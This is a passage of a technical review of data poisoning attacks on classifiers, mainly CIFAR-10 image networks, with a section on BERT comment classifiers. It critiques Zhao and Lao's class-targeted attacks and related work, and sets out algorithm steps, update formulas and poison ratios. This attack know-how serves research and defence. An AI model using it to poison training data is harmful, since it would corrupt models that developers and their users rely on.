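| FL | 27.44% | 16.30% |
| COEG | 78.87% | 79.20% |

The COEG attack worked somewhat less well when the supplanter class was horse, and FL worked somewhat less well when it was cat. The paper gives the difference in CTT as 65.9%, but the two averages differ by 62.9 points. The difference in error rate is smaller, 51.4 points, which suggests the altered image is particularly good at directing errors to the supplanter.

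Zhao and Lao also varied the supplanter class in a mixed-data test with α = 0.5 and again found that the attack worked for different classes. These results are more consistent than those for attacks on single images, where earlier research found that success varied greatly with the pair of classes. But the tests used only three seed images, one frog and two digits. A stronger test would use many seeds from each class and report how much the results vary.

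### Comparison with earlier attacks

Zhao and Lao also compare their results with figures from earlier papers on other attacks, including the 2017 back-gradient attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues and the later pGAN attack. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) builds pGAN from three networks: a generator that makes poisoned images, a classifier that trains on them, and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained both to harm the classifier and to fool the discriminator, which Zhao and colleagues describe in their survey as a balance between effectiveness and stealth.

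These attacks differ too much in their settings for a direct comparison:

| Attack | Model and task | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-gradient | logistic regression, ten digits | 1,000 clean images and up to 60 poisoned | error almost doubled |
| pGAN | neural network, digits 3 and 5 | up to 40% poisoned, with an outlier filter | error rose from 2.5% to over 12% |
| DGM | small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | one poisoned image per attack | accuracy fell from 71.20% to 20.51% |
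| COEG | VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | one poisoned image | error rose from 20% to about 70% |
| COEG | VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 500 clean images and 500 poisoned | error rose from 18.95% to 55.42% |

The back-gradient attack used far less poison than most of the COEG tests. The pGAN images had to get past a filter that removes unusual training data, and pGAN's designers expected plain label flipping to do more damage than pGAN if there was no defence. The COEG tests had no such filter. A larger rise in error under COEG therefore doesn't show that COEG is the stronger attack.

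Zhao and Lao leave the CIFAR-10 result for DGM out of their comparison table, although it is the closest match to their single-image test. DGM lowered accuracy by 50.7 points, and the COEG attack lowered it by about 50. Their own runs of DGM are more informative because both attacks faced the same network and training settings. The COEG attack did much better in those runs, but the settings included a low learning rate, which may have put DGM at a disadvantage.

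A fair comparison would give every attack the same model, clean data, poison fraction and training schedule. Lu et al. (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, set up a benchmark for attacks on overall accuracy. Their method optimises tens of thousands of poisoned examples together, whereas Algorithm 1 alters each image independently. Optimising the images together might strengthen a COEG attack, particularly if some of them currently duplicate one another's effect.

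## Damaging one class while sparing the others

A COES attacker has to ruin a model's accuracy on the victim class without changing its predictions for the other classes, which depend on the same weights.

Kwon, Yoon and Park proposed an attack with this goal in *Selective Poisoning Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a year before Zhao and Lao's paper first appeared. Zhao and Lao describe their work as the first step towards class-by-class goals and don't cite the earlier paper.

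### An earlier attack with an unclear label

The examples in the 2019 paper are mostly about hiding something, such as a nuclear facility from drones or a celebrity from face-recognition systems. The attacker knows the network's structure and weights. Starting from a training image of the chosen class v, the attacker searches for an altered image x′ that makes this loss as low as possible:

loss = fᵥ(x′) − max fᵢ(x′), with the maximum over all classes i ≠ v

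Suppose a picture of a truck has a logit of 8 for "truck", 5 for "automobile" and 2 for "airplane". The loss is 8 − 5 = 3. If altering the picture changes the logits to 4, 6 and 2, the loss falls to −2 and the model classifies the truck as an automobile. This is an evasion attack, so it changes the image in the opposite direction from Zhao and Lao's COEG attack.

Kwon and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. For each dataset, they made 2,500 altered images and trained the model on these plus the whole original training set, so between 4% and 5% of the training data was poisoned. As they added more altered images, accuracy on the chosen class fell, faster towards the end.

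The paper never clearly states which label the altered images carry, although the label determines what the attack does. If the images keep their correct label, the procedure is adversarial training, which developers use to make models resist evasion, and it is unclear why accuracy on the chosen class would collapse. If they carry the label of the class they now resemble, a pretrained model already predicts that label, so at first the images would hardly change its weights. Accuracy fell so far that the images probably had a wrong label of some kind.

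Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that CIFAR-10 images need more distortion than MNIST images is also doubtful. They measure distortion as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, and report averages of 3.56 for MNIST and 67.24 for CIFAR-10. The two figures must use different scales, because if brightness ran from 0 to 1, no CIFAR-10 image could have a distortion above 55.4. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, 67.24 is a typical change of about 1.2 levels per color value, or 0.5% of the range. The MNIST figure, on a scale of 0 to 1, is a typical change of about 13% of the range.

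The poisoned CIFAR-10 images were therefore almost exact copies of real training images. If they had wrong labels, the attack may have worked much like plain label flipping. The paper does not compare the attack with flipping labels on unaltered images, which would show whether the alterations mattered.

### By 43.2% or to 43.2%

According to the journal abstract, the attack reduced accuracy on the chosen class by 43.2% on MNIST, 41.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 55.3% on CIFAR-10, but the results table lists these figures as the accuracy that remained. The table is probably right, because the abstract of the conference version, *Selective Poisoning Attack on Deep Neural Network to Induce Fine-Grained Recognition Error* (2019), reports that accuracy fell "to 43.2% and 55.3%" on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If so, the attack did the least damage on CIFAR-10, where the journal abstract implies it did the most.

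Kwon and colleagues also claim that the attack maintained accuracy on the remaining classes. They give no figures for those classes, but the overall accuracies allow an estimate. The last two rows of this table assume that all ten classes are the same size and started with the same accuracy:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy before the attack | 99.25% | 92.45% | 91.24% |
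| Overall accuracy after the attack | 89.7% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy on the chosen class after the attack | 43.2% | 41.7% | 55.3% |
| Estimated loss on the chosen class | 56 points | 51 points | 36 points |
| Estimated average loss on the other classes | 4.4 points | 6.9 points | 7.5 points |

On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell by 10.3 points. Errors on the chosen class can account for only about 3.6 of those points, so nearly two thirds of the lost accuracy came from the other classes. On MNIST, the error rate on the other nine digits rose from under 1% to about 5%.

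These estimates don't depend much on the assumptions. Even if the clean CIFAR-10 model had recognised every image of the chosen class, the other classes would still have lost about 6.5 points on average. If the journal abstract were right, the average losses on the other classes would be 5.8, 7.9 and 5.3 points. The attack concentrated its damage on the chosen class, but it also lowered accuracy on the others.

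### Zhao and Lao's Algorithm 2

All the poison in the 2019 attack came from the chosen class, which may explain the collateral damage. Zhao and Lao use poisoned images from every class for this reason. They also considered retraining the model on images of every class except the victim class, so that it would gradually lose the ability to recognise that class. They rejected this because, with few retraining images and a low learning rate, this approach would have needed far more data and many more epochs.

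Their method, which they call Algorithm 2, has four steps:

1. Pick the same number of seed images from every class.
2. Alter the victim's images as in the COEG attack, raising the logit of their true class and lowering that of one chosen wrong class. Then label them as the wrong class.
3. Alter the images of every other class by raising the logit of their true class, and keep their correct labels.
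4. Put all the images together and add them to the retraining data.

If trucks are the victim and "airplane" is the wrong label, the attacker produces exaggerated trucks labelled "airplane", together with exaggerated ships labelled "ship", exaggerated frogs labelled "frog" and so on. In symbols, each update to an image x is

- victim class: x − ε · sign(∇ₓ(λfₚ − fₒ))
- any other class: x + ε · sign(∇ₓfₒ)

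where fₒ is the logit of the image's true class and fₚ is the logit of the wrong class.

The signs in the paper's combined loss L are easy to misread. L is λfₚ − fₒ for the victim's images and fₒ for the rest, but the attacker has to minimise the first expression and maximise the second, as the minus and plus signs in the updates show. Minimising both would weaken the true-class features of nine tenths of the poisoned images. Writing the second case as −fₒ would let the attacker minimise both. The printed equations also denote the wrong class by the supplanter's symbol, although a COES attack has no supplanter.

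### Why the correctly labelled images should help

Training on a truck image labelled "airplane" also makes the classifier more likely to predict "airplane" for other kinds of images. Correctly labelled images of the other classes counteract this effect more strongly as it grows.

Suppose the model gives a picture of a ship a probability of 0.80 for "ship" and 0.20 for "airplane". Its error signal, which is 1 minus the probability of the labelled class, is 0.20, so training on it has only a modest effect. If the mislabelled trucks then change the weights so that the gap between the picture's two logits shifts by 2 in favour of "airplane", the probability of "ship" drops to 0.35 and the error signal rises to 0.65. Each further training step on this picture then corrects the weights much more strongly. Trucks have less of this protection because all the truck images the attacker supplies are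 mislabelled, so only the trucks in the clean data provide this correction.

This explains why an attacker would include correctly labelled images, but not why the attacker should exaggerate them. Suppose the alteration doubles the ship's initial logit gap. If the change in weights still shifts the gap by the same amount, the picture's error signal reaches only 0.32, about half the ordinary picture's, so it protects ships less well. But if the gap doubled because all the picture's features doubled, the change in weights also shifts the gap twice as far. The error signal then reaches 0.77, and each training step on the picture has twice the effect for the same error signal, so it protects ships better.

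An experiment that altered only the truck images could decide between these possibilities. Zhao and Lao don't report one, so it is unclear whether altering the other nine classes helps at all.

### Trucks labelled as airplanes

For the main test, Zhao and Lao retrained their CIFAR-10 model on 1,000 images, half of them poisoned, with the same settings as in the COEG experiments. Trucks were the victim class and "airplane" was the wrong label. They compared the attack with two flipped-label baselines, neither of which alters any images:

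- FL-1 gives every poisoned image, whatever its class, a false label.
- FL-2 gives a false label only to the poisoned images of the victim class.

The table shows each class's CFT rate, which is the net number of correct classifications lost to the attack, divided by the number of images the clean model got right. The clean accuracies come from the denominators that fit these rates.

| Class | Clean accuracy | FL-1 | FL-2 | COES |
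|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck (victim) | 87.4% | 18.42% | 8.01% | 51.14% |
| airplane | 86.3% | −13.09% | −3.01% | −7.07% |
| automobile | 90.5% | 3.87% | −1.44% | 0.88% |
| bird | 73.2% | 16.80% | −2.05% | −0.41% |
| cat | 61.1% | 16.20% | −2.29% | 2.29% |
| deer | 77.8% | 32.65% | 2.57% | 5.27% |
| dog | 72.3% | 19.09% | 2.67% | 3.32% |
| frog | 85.1% | 22.44% | −0.59% | −0.47% |
| horse | 87.5% | 8.34% | −0.11% | 0.11% |
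| ship | 89.3% | 15.45% | −0.78% | 0.22% |

FL-1 reduced accuracy on deer and frogs more than on trucks. FL-2 spared the other classes but had little effect on trucks. The COES attack reduced accuracy on trucks far more than either baseline did, and no other class lost more than 5.27%.

After the COES attack, the model correctly classified 447 fewer truck images in the test set and 22 fewer images from the other nine classes combined. Overall accuracy fell from 81.05% to about 76.4%, with trucks accounting for about 95% of the loss. Accuracy on the other classes fell by an average of about a quarter of a percentage point. The corresponding estimate for the 2019 attack on CIFAR-10 is 7.5 points, although the two experiments used different models and training methods.

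The rise in accuracy on airplanes surprised Zhao and Lao, but a model that predicts "airplane" more often also classifies more of the real airplanes correctly.

The paper doesn't name the false label in FL-1, but it was almost certainly "airplane", since that is the only class that gained. FL-1 would then be the same as the flipped-label attack in the COEG tests. The overall error rates are consistent with this, at about 29.9% for FL-1 and 30.14% for the attack in the COEG tests.

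For one figure in the table, the FL-1 rate for airplanes, the paper's main text gives −3.90% and its appendix twice gives −13.09%. The appendix is probably right. The clean model classified 863 airplanes correctly, and a gain of 113 images gives −13.09%, while no whole number of images gives −3.90%. The appendix figure also continues the trend at lower poison fractions, where the rate goes from −5.57% to −12.98%.

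### Possible overlap between training and test images

The figures for the spared classes may be slightly too good. Zhao and Lao describe using 1,000 images for training and 9,000 for testing in their CIFAR-10 experiments. These add up to 10,000, the size of the official test set, so the retraining images may have come from that set. But the CFT rates are consistent with testing on all 10,000 images, which would then include the ones the model had just been trained on.

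The effect on the result for trucks would be small, since the attacker could have relabelled at most about 50 of the 447 lost trucks. The result for the spared classes could change more. The retraining set would have contained about 900 images of those classes, all correctly labelled, and the clean model would have misclassified about 177 of them. If retraining corrected all of those errors, the average loss on images that the model hadn't trained on would be about 2.5 points instead of a quarter of a point. Even at this upper limit, the collateral damage would be modest. Testing on images that weren't used for retraining would remove the doubt.

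### Fifty wrong labels

The attack used fewer wrong labels than its poison fraction of 0.5 suggests. If the seeds were balanced, as Algorithm 2 requires, only 50 of the 500 poisoned images were trucks, and the other 450 had correct labels. So about 5% of the labels in the retraining set were wrong. FL-1 used about 450 to 500 wrong labels and did much less damage to trucks.

The attacker still has to supply half the retraining set, and the alterations are large. Zhao and Lao changed pixels in steps of 0.3, as in the COEG attack, so an inspector might notice the altered images even when their labels are correct.

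The number of mislabelled trucks predicts the results well. The table combines the tests of different poison fractions and of different retraining set sizes, all at the same learning rate:

| Retraining images | α | Mislabelled trucks, if seeds are balanced | Truck CFT, FL-2 | Truck CFT, COES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.14% | 4.92% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.83% | 7.89% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 3.20% | 15.79% |
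| 500 | 0.5 | 25 | 4.35% | 24.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 30 | 5.03% | 28.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 40 | 5.84% | 38.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 8.01% | 51.14% |

Under the COES attack, each mislabelled truck raised the CFT rate for trucks by roughly one percentage point, whatever its share of the retraining set. As in the COEG tests, a larger set also meant more training steps. Zhao and Lao take the weak results on small sets as evidence that the COES goal is hard. But those sets may have contained too few mislabelled trucks, and training for more epochs might compensate.

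The COES attack reduced accuracy on the truck class by four to six and a half times as much as FL-2 did with the same number of false labels. Accuracy on the spared classes changed little throughout. Of these, the deer class had the largest loss in most tests, at up to 6.43%.

Even so, the COES attack did far less damage than the label flipping in Dahme's study of vehicle sounds. The COES attack removed about half of the model's correct answers on trucks, with half of the trucks in the CIFAR-10 retraining set mislabelled, assuming the clean half of the set also contained about 50 trucks. Dahme relabelled only about a quarter of the training trucks, and suggests that too few correctly labelled ones remained for the model to learn a coherent representation of the class.

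The difference may arise because Dahme trained a network with poisoned data in its main training set, while Zhao and Lao's network had already learned from CIFAR-10's clean training images, which include 5,000 trucks. Their attack then had to undo that learning with fifty poisoned trucks and a tiny learning rate. Cars also made up a large majority of Dahme's data, which probably made that network more likely to label uncertain cases "car".

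### The learning rate changes the comparison

The COES attack's advantage over FL-2 depends heavily on the learning rate. Zhao and Lao varied the rate with 1,000 retraining images and α = 0.5, and found these CFT rates for trucks:

| Learning rate | FL-1 | FL-2 | COES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.21% | 4.46% | 27.80% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 18.42% | 8.01% | 51.14% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 48.86% | 25.51% | 66.59% |
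| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.66% | 41.30% | 65.90% |

They conclude that their attack is less affected by changes in the learning rate, and the table supports this. At the lowest rate, it did six times as much damage as FL-2. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings would therefore prefer it.

But at the highest learning rate it did only 1.6 times as much damage. FL-2 also spared the other classes at that rate. Most of them gained accuracy, and the largest loss was 3.21%, for deer. So relabelling about 50 trucks, without altering any images, came fairly close to the COES goal. Zhao and Lao present the weak baselines in their main test as evidence that earlier methods can't achieve the goal. It would be more accurate to conclude that plain label flipping fails when the learning rate is very low. Even the highest rate in the table is hardly extreme, since it is a hundred times lower than the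 rate at which the original model began training.

The COES attack stops improving above a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. The slight drop at the highest rate is a difference of only six test images and could easily be chance. Correctly labelled trucks in the clean half of the data may limit the attack, since a higher learning rate strengthens their effect too. At its strongest, the attack reduced accuracy on trucks from 87.4% to 29.2%.

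### The ImageNet test

Zhao and Lao also attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones. The CFT rate for the victim class was 62%. They found the other classes harder to control than on CIFAR-10. They suggested that having so many classes makes it harder to separate one class's features from the rest.

The attack can't have followed Algorithm 2 exactly. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 100 images can't include the same number from each. At least 900 classes had no poisoned image to preserve their accuracy, which might also explain why they were harder to control. Since the paper doesn't describe how the seeds were divided, the number of wrong labels is unknown and could be anywhere from a handful to nearly all of the 100.

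The result is also imprecise, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class. If the 62% is 31 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 74%. If Zhao and Lao divided by the number of images that the clean model got right, as they did for CIFAR-10, the sample was smaller and the interval is wider. In the spared classes, a single image changes the rate by at least two percentage points, so some of the variation among them is probably noise.

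As in the single-image COEG test, the paper reports no baseline for ImageNet. FL-2 would have been easy to run, and the CIFAR-10 results show that it can do considerable damage at some learning rates. Without that comparison, the 62% can't be attributed to the alterations.

### Altering every image of a class

An attacker who controls all the training images of the victim class can do much better, without any false labels. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) describes tests on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker adds a faint pattern to every training image of randomly chosen classes and leaves the other classes unchanged. With one altered class, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 2.4% of clean test images from that class and 94.6% of those from the other classes. With five altered classes, the figures were 3.1% and 93.8%.

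The patterns in these tests were error-minimising noise, which an attacker computes to make the training loss as low as possible. But the attacker doesn't need gradients. The same paper replaced this noise with blocky random patterns that differed between classes and were similar for all images within a class. One altered class had an accuracy of 2.7%, compared with 94.7% for the rest. Making these patterns for the whole dataset took under three seconds and didn't require a graphics processor.

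These patterns work as shortcuts. If every training picture of a truck has the same kind of faint pattern, the network can learn to recognise the pattern instead of the truck. Test pictures of trucks don't have the pattern, so the network fails to recognise them. It learns the other classes normally, from clean images. Since no image has a false label, the network also isn't trained to label trucks as airplanes, which avoids one source of damage to the other classes.

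The method also worked on face recognition. The attacker altered the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a dataset. The trained network recognised those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80% of the time.

The shortcut requires more control over the training data, because clean trucks would teach the network what trucks look like and the shortcut would lose its effect. When *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* tested training data in which half the images, drawn from all classes, were clean, the network still reached 92.9% accuracy. The COES attack needs no control over the clean trucks, but it leaves the model able to recognise many of them.

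### One victim class and no repeated runs

The CIFAR-10 evidence for the COES attack comes from one victim class and one wrong label, since all the tests of poison fraction, learning rate and set size use trucks labelled "airplane". Zhao and Lao varied the supplanter class in their COEG tests but report no such variation in these tests.

Trucks may be a hard class to attack, which would make the attack's success against them more impressive. *MetaPoison* (2020) tests a different kind of attack, in which correctly labelled poison makes a network misclassify one particular image. It covers all 100 pairings of CIFAR-10 classes and averages each pairing's success rate over ten trained networks. Its attack could succeed for every pairing, but trucks were the hardest class to have misclassified and frogs the easiest. That ranking may not hold for an attack that uses false labels against a whole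 class, but it shows that results from a single pairing can be misleading.

Zhao and Lao also don't report repeated runs. The truck result of 51% has a sampling error of about three points, but it could vary more with different seed images or training order. In their COEG tests, error rates that should have been nearly the same differed by almost 14 points.

The paper gives no precision figures or confusion matrix for the COES attack, so it is unclear how the model labeled the misclassified trucks. If it labeled all 447 as airplanes, about a third of its "airplane" predictions would be wrong, or more if it also mistook other classes for airplanes.

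No one seems to have independently replicated the COES experiments. In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues cite the paper among studies showing that bilevel methods can compromise a whole class "with minimal perturbations", but they didn't retest the attack. Their description also doesn't fit COES, which avoids solving the bilevel problem and changes pixels by large amounts.

Later studies with the same goal have often used plain label flipping, particularly in federated learning. In the attack that *GShield* (2025) addresses, each malicious participant changes every label of one class to another before training. This is FL-2 carried out by several participants over many rounds. Whether altered images would make it more effective is an open question. The answer probably depends on the learning rate and the number of rounds, since flipped labels did much more damage in the CIFAR-10 tests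 when the model trained faster.

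## Why some classes and groups are easier to damage than others

Zhao and Lao tested their COES attack on CIFAR-10 with only one victim class, so their results can't show why some classes take more poison to damage than others. Subpopulation attacks, which target smaller groups such as green cars, provide better evidence because researchers have compared thousands of them.

### Choosing a group and poisoning it

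Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add examples to the training set. This attacker knows the network's architecture and has a second dataset of the same kind as the developer's, but doesn't have the developer's data or weights.

They choose groups in two ways. FeatureMatch uses annotations, for instance to select everyone of a certain age and race in a set of face photographs. ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a substitute network on the second dataset, takes the features that one of its layers computes for each image, and runs a standard algorithm that sorts the images into 100 clusters. (An attacker inside the training software can instead train a detector for the chosen group, as *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes.)

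The poison consists of examples from the group, all with the same false label. Its amount depends on the poison ratio, the number of poisoned examples for each clean training example in the group. At a ratio of 1, a group with 120 clean images gets 120 poisoned ones, which is less than 0.5% of a training set of 25,000. The table shows how much the error rate rose on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five worst-hit clusters:

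| Model | Clean accuracy | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.3% | 16.3 points | 32.7 points | 48.0 points |
| Pretrained VGG-16, all layers fine-tuned | 86.3% | 29.4 points | 61.6 points | 62.7 points |

At a ratio of 1, the error rate outside the attacked clusters rose by 1.4 percentage points for the small network and 1.3 for VGG-16. An average cluster contains only about 100 of the 10,000 test images, so a rise of 1.3 points over the other 9,900 means about 130 more misclassified images, which is more than the attack can have added inside the cluster. Some of the rise may be ordinary variation between training runs. In an attack on a whole class of 1,000 test images, the same number of errors outside the target would be small by comparison.

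The averages also cover only the five worst results out of 100, so they overstate the damage to a typical group. Some groups were tiny. In a test on faces, the worst-hit annotated group lost exactly 40 points at all three ratios, which suggests that it had only a few test images.

ClusterMatch, which targets clusters, usually did more damage than FeatureMatch, which targets annotated groups. On the Adult dataset, where a model uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the worst-hit cluster lost 66.7 points of accuracy at a ratio of 2, and the worst-hit annotated group lost 25. For the small CIFAR-10 network, clusters based on raw pixels lost 18.7 points on average, while clusters based on the network's last layer lost 32.7. Groups are therefore easier to attack when the network computes similar features for all their members.

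A whole class is more varied than a cluster, and another experiment suggests that this variety protects it. The experiment used an existing attack, Witches' Brew, to target 30 CIFAR-10 images of one class at a time. The attack made the model misclassify 7.2% of the targeted images when they were chosen at random from the class, and 13.4% when they came from one cluster within it.

### When better poison doesn't help

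Jagielski and colleagues also tried to improve the poisoned images with gradients. Influence functions use the Hessian to estimate how a change to a training image affects the trained model. The team's faster method, gradient optimisation, leaves the Hessian out, which amounts to assuming that training takes a single step. They tested both on ten groups in a task that classifies faces by gender, at a ratio of 1:

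| Poison | VGG-16, last layer trained | VGG-16, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels only | 8.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Gradient optimisation | 15.5 points | 18.2 points |
| Influence functions | 38.6 points | too slow to run |

Influence functions took 5.4 hours per attack on the smaller task, and gradient optimisation took 40 seconds. When the developer trained all the layers, gradient optimisation made the poison less effective than plain label flipping. Zhao and Lao's attacks also avoid the Hessian, but they beat label flipping on fully trained networks. Zhao and Lao used far lower learning rates and a different objective, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do show that an alteration that works against one training method may be useless against another.

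### Groups of the same size

Rose, Suya and Evans, in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, looked for properties that predict how much poison it takes to damage a group. They attacked two-class linear support vector machines. They measured difficulty as the smallest number of poisoned examples that made the model misclassify at least half the group, divided by the number of clean training examples. They had first required the model to misclassify the whole group, but a few outliers often determined the result.

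Rose and colleagues' attack starts from a target model, a model that misclassifies the group. The attacker then adds examples that pull training towards it. The number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the target model. For one group, the attack needed 87 with a good target model and 647 with a poor one. The researchers therefore tried several target models per group and kept the successful attack that used the fewest poisoned examples.

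Experiments on 1,430 artificial datasets, each made of two clouds of points in a plane, varied the distance between the clouds and the share of random labels. Clustering gave 12,317 groups that the clean model didn't already misclassify. When the two classes overlapped, nearly all groups were easy to attack. In one such dataset, the hardest group shown needed poison equal to 3.5% of the clean data. When the classes were far apart, groups differed much more. In one such dataset, the poison needed ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the clean data.

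The researchers then tested four possible predictors of difficulty: the group's size, the clean model's accuracy on the group, its loss on the group, and the loss difference. The loss difference is how much worse the best available target model fits the clean training data than the clean model does. Only the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty.

An attacker should need more poisoned examples when the target model's loss on the clean data is much higher than the clean model's. Suppose the clean model has a total loss of 100 on the clean data and the target model has 130. Ignoring any penalty on large weights, training can end at the target model only if its total loss on the poisoned examples is at least 30 lower than the clean model's. If each poisoned example can contribute at most 2 to that gap, the attacker needs at least 15. If the target model's loss on the clean data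 were 300 higher than the clean model's, the attacker would need at least 150.

The other three measures don't account for what surrounds the group. A straight boundary can cut off a group at the edge of its class without affecting much else, but cutting off a group surrounded by correctly classified examples will cause many of them to be misclassified too. Rose and colleagues show two groups of similar size, at about the same distance from the boundary, that the clean model classified perfectly, yet one needed half as much poison as the other.

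The researchers also attacked 2,736 groups in the Adult dataset, each defined by up to three attributes, such as occupation and sex. Again the loss difference predicted difficulty and the other measures didn't. They also looked for a predictor with an everyday meaning. All the attacked people were low earners, but some people with the same attributes were high earners. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, those with a larger share of such high earners were generally easier to attack. But difficulty still varied widely among groups with similar shares. Among women in clerical jobs, attacking those listed as "unmarried" took poison equal to 2% of the clean data, and attacking those listed as "not in family" took 7%.

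The experiment's design partly explains the strong correlation, since the attack pulls the model towards the same kind of target model that defines the loss difference. The evidence would be more convincing if the loss difference also predicted the results of an attack that uses no target model. The study also covers only linear models, whose decision boundaries can't curve around a group.

### Larger models

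A more flexible model can change its answer for one group without changing its answers for the surrounding examples. In the extreme case, it decides each group separately by the majority of that group's labels, so an attacker who supplies more false labels than there are true ones determines the model's answer for that group. Jagielski and colleagues used this idea to prove that some learners can't be defended, and Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues used it in *Fragile Giants* to predict that larger models would be more vulnerable.

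They tested the prediction in 1,626 poisoning experiments on three datasets: Adult, the online comments of CivilComments, and the celebrity photographs of CelebA. Instead of adding examples, they flipped the labels of existing ones, so a ratio of 2 means that two thirds of a group's labels were false. The table shows how much more accuracy the largest model lost than the smallest, as a percentage of the smallest model's loss:

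| Dataset | Models | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | logistic regression and small neural networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | four BERT language models | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 0% | 22% |

This is stronger evidence than the gap between Jagielski and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks, because here the attacks targeted the same annotated groups in every model. The CIFAR-10 clusters differed between networks, and when the team attacked VGG-16 using clusters from a ResNet-50, the average damage fell from 61.6 points to 15.7.

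The effect of model size was strongest for medium-sized groups. For the group of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, the attack lowered BERT Tiny's accuracy by 2 points and BERT Medium's by 82. For the largest groups, the models differed by only one or two points at the higher ratios. The smallest groups lost little accuracy, an average of 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA.

That last result is odd if models follow the majority of labels in each group, since most of a small group's labels were false at the higher ratios. The models probably classified these examples using features that the examples shared with the rest of the data. CivilComments may have another explanation, because the four smallest groups tested all consisted of toxic comments. If the clean models already misclassified many of those comments, poisoning could not have lowered accuracy much further.

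*Fragile Giants* found that larger groups suffered more, while Rose and colleagues found no link with size. *Fragile Giants* measured the damage when poison was added in proportion to a group's size, so larger groups also received far more poison. At a ratio of 2, the group of 314 comments contained about 209 false labels and a group of 5,541 contained about 3,700. Rose and colleagues instead measured how much poison was needed to damage each group.

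### What averages over images hide

Images within a class also differ in how easily they can be attacked. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* examines attacks on single test images, in which the attacker makes small changes to 1% of the training images and leaves their labels correct. In one experiment, the researchers tried to get each of 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10 classified as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per attack. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks succeeded in every run and 17.4% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

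To predict which images are hard to attack, the researchers trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs each and measured how often the models classified each image correctly across all epochs. They call this ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time on the 50 images with the highest EPA and 93.8% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. In a test with ten images of each kind, a poison fraction of 0.1% achieved a 70% success rate on easy-to-attack images, while a fraction of 5% achieved 72.5% on hard-to-attack ones.

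EPA is much less useful for ordinary images than for these extremes. On 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of the main attack was only −0.14, so it explained about 2% of the variation. With a second attack, the correlation was −0.51. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, EPA failed to rank images correctly by how easy they were to attack, and in one test the images it ranked easiest were the hardest. The researchers suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for stable predictions.

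A CFT rate is also an average over images. Zhao and Lao's attack removed 51% of the correct answers on trucks, but it may mainly have affected trucks that were hard for the clean model to learn. If so, the first errors in a class take less poison to cause than the last ones, and the amount needed to halve a class's accuracy is a poor guide to the amount needed to reduce it to zero. Jagielski and colleagues saw something similar in their groups, none of which fell to zero accuracy even at a ratio of 2.

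### Does a small class need less poison?

A larger class probably takes more poisoned examples to damage, in absolute numbers. The loss difference can be calculated for a whole class in the same way as for a group. Suppose a flexible network gives each truck a 99% probability of being a truck and a 1% probability of being an airplane, and the attacker wants a target model that reverses these probabilities. Each clean truck then adds 4.6 to the target model's loss relative to the clean model's, and each truck labelled "airplane" subtracts 4.6, so the attacker needs at least as many false labels as there are clean trucks. Exaggerated trucks, such as those in the COES attack, could in principle reduce this number. If the clean model gave them only a 0.01% probability of being airplanes, each would offset about two clean trucks.

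*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) leads to a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to the conjecture, if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If the learner needs ten truck examples and trucks are 2% of the data, it needs about 500 examples in total, so a training set of 50,000 tolerates at most about 100 poisoned ones. If trucks were 10% of the data, the limit would be about 500. The conjecture concerns single inputs and gives only the order of magnitude. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) warns against applying it to many inputs at once, because the poison that works on one may not work on another.

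But class size and false labels alone don't explain the results of attacks on whole classes:

| Attack | Poison ratio within the class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dahme, trucks labelled as cars | 0.36 | 95.7% of trucks classified as cars |
| Tolpegin and colleagues, dogs labelled as cats | 0.67 | recall on dogs fell from 69.2% to 0% |
| Zhao and Lao, FL-2, trucks labelled as airplanes | about 1 in the retraining set | 8.0% of correct answers on trucks lost |
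| Perifanis and Pavlidis, circles labelled as donuts | 1.8 | 12.6% of circles classified as donuts |

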